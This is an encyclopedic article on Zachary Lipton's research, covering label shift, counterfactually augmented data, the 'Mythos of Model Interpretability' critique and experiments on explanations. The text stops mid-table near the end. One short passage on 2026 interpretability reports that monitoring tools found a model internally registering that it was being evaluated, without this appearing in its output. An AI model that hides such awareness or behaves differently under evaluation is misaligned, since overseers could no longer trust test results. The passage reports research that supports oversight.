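# Zachary Lipton's critique of model interpretability and his work at Carnegie Mellon

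## Zachary Lipton, his laboratory and the gap between test scores and real use

Zachary Lipton is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. In machine learning, programs derive their behavior from examples rather than from rules written out by a programmer. Lipton is known for "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", a 2016 paper in which he argued that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant or what interpretability was for. The term is a loose name for several properties that supposedly let people understand a model. Much of his other research is on the related problem of why a model that scores well in the laboratory can do badly in a hospital.

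Zachary Lipton earned a bachelor's degree in economics and mathematics from Columbia University in 2007, then a master's (2015) and a doctorate (2017) in computer science from the University of California, San Diego, according to his Carnegie Mellon University faculty page. He joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 2018 and directs the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab there. He has also worked as a research scientist at Amazon AI and co-wrote *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free interactive textbook that mixes explanation with runnable code.

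Alongside his university post, Lipton has worked for Abridge, a company whose software drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Abridge (2023) announced him as its first chief scientific officer in February of that year, after he had advised the company for several years. He later became chief technology officer as well. In May 2026 Abridge (2026) named San Oo to the technology post, and Healthcare Dive reported that Lipton had moved to a science advisory role after receiving tenure at Carnegie Mellon. He kept his professorship throughout. Carnegie Mellon University's more recent profile, *Zachary Lipton*, and the ACMI Lab website have continued to list his old Abridge titles. Lipton's June 2026 post announcing that he was leaving Google DeepMind was a joke about real departures from that company, which Kahn (2026) described the same week in *Defections from Google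 DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*.

Lipton explained to Thomas (2023), in *Reliable deep learning in dynamic environments*, that the lab's name has two meanings. All learning from data is approximate, just as a run of coin tosses gives only an estimate of the coin's bias. The tasks people train systems on are also approximations, often crude, of what they want the systems to do. They train a model to make predictions although they need help making a decision, or train it on one hospital's records and hope it will work in another. At the time of the interview, about a dozen doctoral students worked on such gaps. Abridge was among the lab's funders, and the acknowledgments of *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), a lab paper, list it with Amazon, Salesforce and Facebook.

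### What a test score promises

The gap is easiest to see in supervised learning, where a program receives examples with the right answers (labels) and has to produce answers for new examples. Suppose the examples are film reviews and the labels are "positive" and "negative". A linear model keeps one number, a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. To classify a review, the program multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds up the products and checks whether the total is above or below a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the answers fit the labels as well as possible. A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function before the next layer. It can capture far more complicated patterns, but it may contain many millions of weights, and a single weight seldom means anything by itself.

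Before training a model, researchers usually set aside a random share of the labeled examples as test data and keep the rest as training data. The model's test score is the share of test examples it gets right. Because the split is random, both sets are samples of the same population, and the score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on further cases from that population, with no guarantee for any other. In the interview with Thomas, Lipton complained that claims of superhuman accuracy on medical tasks typically rest on this kind of test, while a small difference in how a clinic captures its images can ruin the same system's accuracy.

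This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Lipton told Thomas that without further assumptions "we are simply out of luck". He also said that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image supposedly most important to a model's output, are no help at all with this problem. The lab's methods start from an explicit assumption about what has changed and what has stayed the same.

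### Label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays in August. In the training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the detector flags about that share. In January it flags 5%. Since the detector is the same, the patient population must have changed. The hospital wants to know how common pneumonia now is and whether it can still rely on the detector, but it has no new diagnoses to check against.

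Their answer relies on the label-shift assumption that the classes have become more or less common, but cases within each class look the same as before. For example, pneumonia is more common in January than in August, but pneumonia patients' X-rays look the same. If *x* is the image and *y* is the diagnosis, *p(y)* changes but *p(x|y)* does not. This assumption suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Covariate shift, the better-studied alternative, assumes that *p(y|x)* stays fixed. This fails in an epidemic because a cough, normally weak evidence of pneumonia, becomes much stronger evidence when half the town is ill.

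An invented example with round numbers gives the whole method. A test catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. In the training data 10% of patients were sick, so it flagged 18% of them. Now it flags 50%. If *p* is the present share of sick patients, the flagged patients are 90% of the sick plus 10% of the healthy:

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.5

The solution is *p* = 0.5, so the share of sick patients has risen from 10% to 50% and the share of healthy patients has fallen from 90% to 50%. When the hospital retrains its model, it should give each sick case in the old data a weight of 5 (0.5 divided by 0.1) and each healthy case a weight of about 0.56 (0.5 divided by 0.9). These weights apply to the training examples and are separate from the model's internal weights. The correction also matters for individual patients, because a flagged patient's chance of being sick has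 risen from 50% to 90%.

The method doesn't require looking inside the model, which can be a neural network that no one understands. The model can even be inaccurate, provided that its error rates are known from labeled data. With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system, which Lipton and colleagues write as **C***w* = *μ*, where **C** is the confusion matrix (how often each output coincides with each true class in the old data), *μ* holds the share of each output in the new data, and *w* holds the unknown weights. Solving for *w* requires that **C** be invertible. In the two-class case, this means only that the test must flag the sick and the healthy at different rates. A weak test still works in principle, but it magnifies sampling error. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate of *p* by 1.25 points if those rates are 90% and 10%, but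 by 10 points if they are 55% and 45%. The paper's error bound has the same form and grows as **C** gets closer to being non-invertible.

The method depends on the assumption, though. Suppose that 10% of patients are still sick, but the clinic has bought a new scanner, and the test wrongly flags about 46% of healthy patients on its images. The test will again flag 50% of all patients, and the method will wrongly indicate an epidemic. The two situations can't be distinguished from the outputs alone. Lipton and colleagues propose checking for this by comparing the reweighted old inputs with the new ones, and they recommend the method as one of the first things to try even where the assumption is doubtful. Their experiments do not establish how well it would work in such cases, because they created the shift themselves by resampling the classes in standard collections of small images (handwritten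 digits, and photographs of animals and vehicles), which guarantees that the assumption holds.

After submitting the paper, Lipton and his co-authors learned that epidemiologists had published a version of the basic estimator in 1966. Their paper added the error analysis and the use with modern high-dimensional data. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) calls the invertible confusion matrix a strong requirement and traces the later methods that relax it. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the best-performing established approach now uses a model's calibrated probabilities, which are adjusted to match observed frequencies, and clearly outperforms confusion matrices. The older framework is still in use, and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) extends it to give a range of plausible weights instead of the 2018 method's single estimate.

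### Counterfactually augmented data

Reweighting changes how much each class counts, but it does not remove misleading patterns that a model has learned within the classes. A review classifier may treat the word "horror" as evidence of a negative review because people who reviewed horror films in the training data happened to dislike them. Such a pattern is often called spurious, but Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that ordinary statistical learning cannot distinguish spurious patterns from others, since "horror" and "dreadful" both predict the label. They use causal reasoning to make the distinction. If someone changed the film's genre but left the reviewer's opinion alone, the label would stay the same, so the genre is not what makes the review negative.

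They then paid people to make the opposite kind of change. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The final set contained 2,440 reviews paired with their revisions, including 1,707 pairs for training. The researchers collected a second set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The two sets together cost $10,778.

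The accuracy figures for film reviews, in percent, cover a linear model, an older type of neural network (a Bi-LSTM) and BERT, a larger network that Google had already trained on a great deal of general text:

| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
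| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

A linear model with 80% accuracy on ordinary test reviews did no better than chance once people had edited those reviews. Doubling the ordinary training data barely helped. Training on both the original and edited versions did help, though it lowered accuracy on the original reviews by one or two points. The linear model's weights probably show why. Trained on only one version, it gave high positive weight to words such as "romantic" and high negative weight to "horror". Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each appears in both a positive and a negative version of the same review, and its predictive value cancels out.

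The gains on revised reviews call for some caution, because editing leaves traces that a model may exploit. BERT could tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time. Reviews from other sources are a better test. On Yelp reviews, the linear model scored 87.6%, up from 81.8% when trained on the same number of unedited reviews, and BERT scored 89.4%, up from 85.3%. Results on Amazon reviews and Twitter posts were similar, with one small exception among ten comparisons. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, offered a causal account of why training on revised reviews works.

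The case is much weaker for natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues had tested their inference models only on original and revised pairs from one source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used the same 8,300 training pairs but tested on sentences from other kinds of text. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did no better with the edited data than with 8,300 ordinary pairs, and it did worse on test sentences with an irrelevant negation added. Minimal edits also repeat most of the original wording, so the edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one. Earlier work had suggested that an edit takes a worker as long as a new example. If so, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data, though Huang and colleagues still considered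 them useful for building harder tests.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identified one way such data can fail. If the premise describes two children eating pizza, an editor might change "two children are eating" to "two children are drinking" to create a contradiction. The model learns to rely on the verb, but it also learns to ignore "two", because that word stayed the same when the label changed, as a spurious word would. It will then miss the contradiction in "three children are eating". In a simplified linear setting, where the spurious signal is as strong as the genuine one, Joshi and He prove that edits covering less than about 77% of the genuine signal (measured by its squared strength) make the model perform worse than it would with no edits.

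Their experiments support this. A model whose training edits were all insertions scored 55.0% on edits that used negation, while one trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3%. Accuracy on unfamiliar text rose as they mixed in more types of edit without increasing the number of examples. With the full variety of edits that workers had produced, edited data beat ordinary inference data only up to about 2,000 examples. The advantage also shrank with better models, as BERT gained half a point from edited data while RoBERTa lost almost four. The edits even strengthened the known shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction, because workers often created contradictions by adding "no" or "not".

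Later researchers have used machines to try to produce more varied edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues generated looser and larger rewrites, which beat the human minimal edits in some settings. Language models now write many of the counterfactuals, but results still vary. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that robustness generally improved across languages on one multilingual dataset. *Macro* (2026) compared three sources of machine-written edits on two multilingual datasets. Only one source helped on both, and another lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. Ordinary training had already produced most of the available improvement.

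## The argument of "The Mythos of Model Interpretability"

Lipton's best-known argument began as a blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, which he published on the data science website KDnuggets in April 2015, while he was a doctoral student. In it he questioned the popular view that neural networks are black boxes while simple linear models are interpretable. He pointed out that anyone can measure the accuracy of a black box, yet people call some accurate models interpretable and others not. By "interpretable", then, they must mean something other than accurate.

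A year later he turned the post into a workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). He reviewed the research literature and found that authors used "interpretability" for quite different properties. The magazine *ACM Queue* published a revised version in spring 2018, and *Communications of the ACM* followed in October. The 2018 version keeps the argument, adds doubts about particular techniques and leaves out a passage on European law.

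### What the accuracy score leaves out

The usual way to score a model requires only its predictions and the right answers. Lipton infers that people who want an interpretation as well as that score must have some aim that the score leaves out. For example, a company that uses an algorithm to hire people wants productive employees, but it also wants to choose them ethically and legally. Nobody knows how to write ethics as a mathematical function. If someone did, the company could add that function to the quantity that training maximizes and would no longer need an interpretation for that purpose.

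The inference establishes only that the score is incomplete, not that an interpretation would supply what is missing. Some people may want an interpretation merely for reassurance. Lipton therefore reviewed the literature to find out what researchers hoped to gain, and he identified five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Lipton distinguishes several meanings of trust. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a good enough test score should provide it, and interpretation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, understanding a model may help even when it serves no other purpose. People may also trust a crime forecast to be accurate without trusting it to account for racial bias in the police data. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many.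 If the model errs only where people also err, nothing is lost by relying on it, but if it errs on cases that people get right, human supervision is still worth having.

People who interpret models to learn about causality hope to find out how the world works. Supervised learning finds associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, but an unobserved factor could always be responsible for them. Interpreting a model can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to test.

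Transferability is the ability to cope with distribution shift, including shifts that the model itself causes. Lipton's main example is a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, which Lipton attributed to hospitals treating them more aggressively (he stated this as fact in 2016 and added "presumably" in 2018). If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients might lose the treatment that had protected them. Testing on past records would not reveal the danger, because those records contain the same pattern. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk might notice the problem, but only if they knew enough medicine to find that odd.

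People can also cause a shift on purpose. The credit-scoring company FICO uses a type of linear model and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which lowers their debt ratio. Knowing which factors affect the score makes this easier, so transparency can reduce transferability.

Informativeness matters when a person uses a model's output to make a decision. Lipton compares a model that gives only a prediction to an adviser who, when a doctoral student asks where to submit a paper, only names one conference. A diagnostic model that also pointed to similar past cases could help a doctor without revealing how it works internally. Fairness and ethics are also a concern because courts already use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and the accuracy of those predictions offers little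 assurance that they don't discriminate by race.

### Three forms of transparency

Lipton divides the proposed ways of meeting these aims into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works, and it can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (its weights or other learned numbers) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is a matter of judgment, but human capacity is so limited that any kind of model fails the test if it is large enough. Lipton separates the size of a model from the work needed to make a single prediction. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree with 20 questions on every path has more than a million endpoints, too many to survey, but anyone can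 follow one case through 20 questions.

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly a feature (an input variable) is associated with the label. Requiring intuitive inputs disqualifies many models that use anonymous or heavily processed features.

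Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a unique solution, even on unseen data, which gives some confidence to a company that retrains its models automatically. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers. He adds that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

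### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

A post-hoc explanation draws information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works. Human explanations are also post-hoc in this sense, since people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because they let developers keep an accurate but opaque model and interpret it afterwards.

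Text explanations put a model's behavior into words. In one project that Lipton describes, a program learned to act by trial and error, and a second program learned to describe its strategy by imitating explanations from human players. Because training rewarded the second program for matching what people had said, its descriptions could be plausible but wrong about the first program. Visualizations turn what a network has learned into pictures. When Google researchers altered images to increase the activity of chosen units in a network, dog faces appeared all over the images, probably because the training set contained many animals. Explanation by example reports the cases that a network represents most similarly to the current one, much as doctors cite case studies to support a treatment.

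Local explanations describe a model's behavior around a single input. To make a saliency map, for example, a program calculates the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the input, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. It then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The result is an attribution, which scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to the output.

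In a linear model, the effect of a small change to an input is given by its weight, which is the same whatever the input values. In a neural network, the effect varies with those values. For example, if a model multiplies 1 by 10, a small change to the first number has ten times the effect of the same change to the second, and swapping the numbers reverses this. Lipton warns that changing one pixel can produce a very different saliency map, which shows these effects across an image.

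LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only a model's outputs. To explain why a network labels a photograph "cat", LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighboring pixels, makes many copies with some patches blanked out and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and presents the patches with the largest weights as the explanation.

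In 2018 Lipton objected that researchers mostly apply LIME to models whose gradients they could calculate directly, so it is unclear what they get besides a noisy estimate of the gradient. This is a little unfair, because LIME blanks out whole patches of an image, which is a much bigger change than a gradient measures. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the explanation may depend strongly on how the user divides up the image, and without a defined objective no one can say which division is right. He had the same complaint about text explanations and visualizations, which researchers judged by their appeal, sometimes by asking people which they preferred.

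### Linear models and neural networks

Lipton uses these definitions to argue that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but whether they are more simulatable depends on size. A person could work through a small enough neural network, but not a linear model with a million features.

Linear models are not clearly more decomposable than deep networks. Each weight in a linear model belongs to one feature, but to match a deep network's accuracy, the model often needs features so heavily engineered that they no longer mean much. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs. Lipton concludes that choosing between the two often means trading algorithmic transparency for decomposability. He applies his own definition of decomposability loosely here, since it requires meaningful parameters and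 calculations as well as inputs, and in a deep network usually only the inputs are meaningful.

Even the weight of a familiar feature can mislead. Lipton's example is that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Invented figures for 1,000 old and 1,000 young people show how this happens:

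| Group | Vaccinated people | Of whom had flu | Unvaccinated people | Of whom had flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Vaccination goes with lower flu risk in both age groups. Overall, though, the vaccinated have more flu, because most of them are old. A linear model whose only feature is vaccination gives it a weight of +7.2 percentage points. With age as a second feature, the best-fitting weight for vaccination, by least squares, is −6 points. Both weights are correct for their models, since vaccination does predict higher risk when age is unknown. But anyone who mistook the first weight for the vaccine's effect would advise people against it.

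The example is a good reason not to read weights as causes. A neural network without information on age would also predict more flu among the vaccinated, so the example does not favor neural networks. In a 2019 talk, *Interpretability*, Lipton drew a contrast with the natural sciences, where researchers interpret a model according to how they collected the data and what relationships their theory predicts.

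### Conclusions and a sequel

Besides its point about linear models, the paper draws three conclusions. First, anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term. Researchers can demonstrate transparency directly, but for a post-hoc explanation they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. Second, transparency may conflict with the broader goals of AI, because some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could outperform people on complex tasks. For example, choosing transparent models might win doctors' trust now but prevent better health care later. Third, post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers optimize them to satisfy users. Lipton compares them to explanations of college admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" but disguise racial or gender discrimination.

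Later research has strengthened this last warning. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite reports that attribution and several other methods produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues propose treating explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and tests against alternative hypotheses.

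Lipton's sequel, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), shifted the focus from interpretability techniques to the people arguing about them. Its title comes from a typical plea for interpretable models, in which a researcher says that doctors will not accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton agreed that the discomfort was well founded but asked what the doctors would not accept. Some demands may be impossible to meet. For example, if borrowers want a lender's software to understand what a loan is, no explanation technique can help, because no supervised model understands that.

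He was equally critical of those who dismissed the subject because people can't explain their decisions either. He pointed out that everyone at the conference where he presented the essay could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected this to lead to a trip to California. People who say that humans can't explain themselves still ask others for reasons. According to Lipton, both camps go wrong by leaving "interpretability" undefined. A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but it provides no explanation of what it depends on in the world, while nearly the opposite is true of a human decision-maker.

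Lipton proposed finding out what doctors, borrowers and other affected people want, determining which of their wishes machine learning can satisfy, and inviting them into the discussion. The essay includes no survey of doctors or anyone else, so it identifies a gap in the research without filling it.

### Replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use models that are transparent by design for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes. Rudin disputes that this usually means giving up accuracy. A chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as interpretability rises, but the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Rudin maintains that such a smooth trade-off isn't typical when the features are meaningful.

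This challenges Lipton's worry about sacrificing predictive power, at least for data such as a patient's age and test results. The challenge is weaker for images or sound, where a single input number means little. Lipton's terms also apply to Rudin's proposal, since "transparent by design" could mean that a person can work through the model or only that its parts make sense.

In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubted that interpretability is the right remedy for most of the problems people want it to solve. Several of Lipton's five aims can be met more directly. An auditor can compare a model's error rates across racial groups without looking inside it, and a scientist who wants to know a cause can run an experiment. Lipton's own correction for label shift uses only a model's outputs. The asthma case is harder for Krishnan's view. A hospital could check how the model rates asthma patients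 from its outputs alone, but only if someone already suspected a problem with asthma, and interpretation is most useful when no one knows what to test for.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics*, Valerie Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon accept much of Lipton's critique. They suggest that researchers treat explanation methods as diagnostic tools, matching each method to a specific use and evaluating it for that use. This in effect turns Lipton's demand for a stated objective and evidence into a working procedure.

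### The right to an explanation

Contestability, an affected person's ability to challenge the grounds of a decision and have it changed, is one purpose that Krishnan's objection does not easily remove. In the 2016 paper, Lipton discussed new European Union rules that some scholars read as creating a right to explanation. He asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". He argued that a useful explanation must give clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and that people must be able to contest those claims and have the decision changed if they are false. He found little in the technical literature that addressed this.

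In 2017, scholars still disputed whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. The case, summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

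Under the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise or intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

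In Lipton's terms, the court did not accept disclosing the mechanism as a substitute for an explanation a person can use. The words "actually applied" also count against a plausible explanation that misdescribes the decision. A statement like "with €200 more monthly income you would have passed" (an invented example) comes close to meeting his first condition, since someone can check it by rerunning the assessment. An explanation alone does not meet his second condition, because someone must also have the power and the duty to correct the decision.

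### Neural networks in 2026

When Lipton wrote the paper, the inner workings of deep networks were largely obscure. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since tried to reverse-engineer them, in effect looking for decomposability in networks that no one designed to have it. Some of the largest teams have scaled back this ambition. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly solves practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team's main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research likely to help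 with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey reports more success in translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though not yet as a primary line of defense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one. One language model turns the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

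This gives text explanations a measurable objective, which Lipton had found missing. It doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. But they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes internally represented that it was being evaluated without this appearing in its output. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

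Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about the original goal. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that earlier researchers, himself included, wrongly concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of the units he examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where he draws the line between one job and two. If he is right, large networks are far more decomposable than Lipton or almost anyone else assumed in 2016. They would still lack simulatability, because no one could work through billions of parameters by hand.

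## Experiments on whether explanations help people and models

Lipton's claim that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than neural networks depends on how interpretability is defined. Researchers can test at least one definition, simulatability, on people. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through models from input to output.

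### Working through a model by hand

Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that turns its weighted sum into a probability) and a small neural network. The tree was a flow chart, and the other two were worksheets of multiplications and additions with blanks to fill in. Participants worked out each model's yes-or-no output for one input. They then had to give the output for a slightly different input, this time without blanks for redoing the arithmetic. Guessing would be right half the time on either task. The results cover the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had fully tried:

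| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Decision trees were clearly the easiest. People did better with logistic regression than with the neural network on the second task and on both tasks combined. They also did better with it on the first task, the one closest to Lipton's definition, but that difference could easily be due to chance. After the change to the input, people did no better than guessing on the neural network.

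These results fit the common view of linear models, but they don't refute Lipton, who argued that simulatability depends on size. All the models were tiny, and the data were artificial, with two to five numbers per input. Slack and colleagues dropped a ten-number version because pilot participants took so long, and even with the smaller inputs, some people needed more than 30 minutes for a neural network. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which required over 100 operations, but no tree or logistic regression in the study required that many, so the length of the calculation or the type of model could have caused the failures.

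### Teachers and students

Nobody can work through a large network by hand, so experiments on post-hoc explanations usually test whether people can predict a model's output after seeing explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. In the basic test, the students studied 16 examples of a model's behavior and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 points for a model that estimated incomes from census records, but no method clearly helped with film reviews. The students' ratings did not indicate which explanations helped them predict the effect of changes to an input. This supports Lipton's complaint about researchers who judge explanations by their appeal.

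Such trials are expensive, and people can study only a few examples, so Lipton and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google replaced the human students with machines. Explanation methods needed testing because they disagree. When two popular methods each picked the most important 10% of words in film reviews, their choices overlapped by only 16%, compared with 10% for random picks.

In Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a student model *S* learns to predict the outputs of a teacher model *T*. It never sees the correct labels, so it has to learn the teacher's mistakes too. Its simulation accuracy is the share of new inputs on which the two agree:

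*A*(*S*, *T*) = share of new inputs *x* for which *S*(*x*) = *T*(*x*)

The researchers train one student with explanations and another without. The value of the explanations is the difference:

value = *A*(*S* with explanations, *T*) − *A*(*S* without explanations, *T*)

Neither student sees explanations during the test, because an explanation can give away the answer. Suppose a method highlights the first word of a review whenever the teacher's output is positive and the second word whenever it is negative. A student that saw these highlights in the test could get every answer right without learning anything about how the teacher decides. The highlights don't help a student that is tested without them, and in the main comparison below, a version of this method reduced the student's accuracy to 88.3%, from 92.6% with no explanations.

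The two most successful methods in that comparison were attention weights and integrated gradients. Many language networks, including BERT, process a text by repeatedly taking weighted averages over its words, and the attention weights are each word's weight in these averages. The network calculates them for each text. They look like importance scores because they are never negative and add up to one.

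Integrated gradients extend the gradients used in saliency maps. For each value in the input, the method averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the change in the value. If a model multiplies two input values, 1 and 10, the ordinary gradients are 10 and 1. Along a line from zero and zero, the average gradients are 5 and 0.5. Multiplying these by 1 and 10 gives each value a score of 5, and the scores add up to the model's output of 10.

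In the main comparison, both teacher and student were BERT models of the same size, and the student learned from 2,000 film reviews. Each explanation method highlighted 10% of the words. Training rewarded the student for directing its own attention to the highlighted words, a technique called attention regularization. The student's predictions matched the teacher's on 92.6% of new reviews without explanations, 92.6% with LIME, 93.6% with integrated gradients and 95.2% with attention weights, which removed about a third of the disagreements.

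This way of training might favor attention weights, because the student learns where to direct its attention. Pruthi and colleagues point out that attention weights also helped an older type of network that has no attention mechanism and learned to predict the highlighted words instead. With 4,000 examples, its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.1%. But random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so most of that gain may not have depended on which words were important. The choice of measure also matters. LIME came first on two older measures, which delete words from a text and check how much the output changes. Pruthi and colleagues object that these measures test a model on texts unlike its training data, and that LIME learns from texts altered in a similar way.

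They also ran a trial with 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's output for 20 reviews without them. Half the reviews were ones the teacher had misclassified, so that people could not succeed just by judging the sentiment. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with about ten people per group, the trial could have missed a real benefit. It does show that the machine results establish little about people, who can't study thousands of examples.

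### Editing reviews to fool a detector

Predicting a model's output may be too hard a test, because someone can learn that a few words matter without being able to work out the combined effect of all the words in a text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), another study from Lipton's group, therefore added a second task. Participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this problem, while the models reach almost 90%, so participants had few correct intuitions to rely on.

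For each review, participants first guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that output. They could change "my husband and I" to "we", for example, but they could not alter the reviewer's experience of the hotel. The model's confidence updated as they typed. Most groups saw highlighted words in the 20 training rounds. No group saw them in the 10 test rounds, which alternated with the training. The study had 173 participants, about 25 per group, and lasted 90 minutes.

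One group saw an unusual explanation of BERT. The researchers had trained a linear model to imitate BERT's outputs on 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT 88.2% of the time. They highlighted words according to the imitation's weights. A further group also saw a list of the 20 words that the imitation associated most strongly with each class. The last two columns give results from the test rounds:

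| Detector | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Confidence reduction (points) | Outputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
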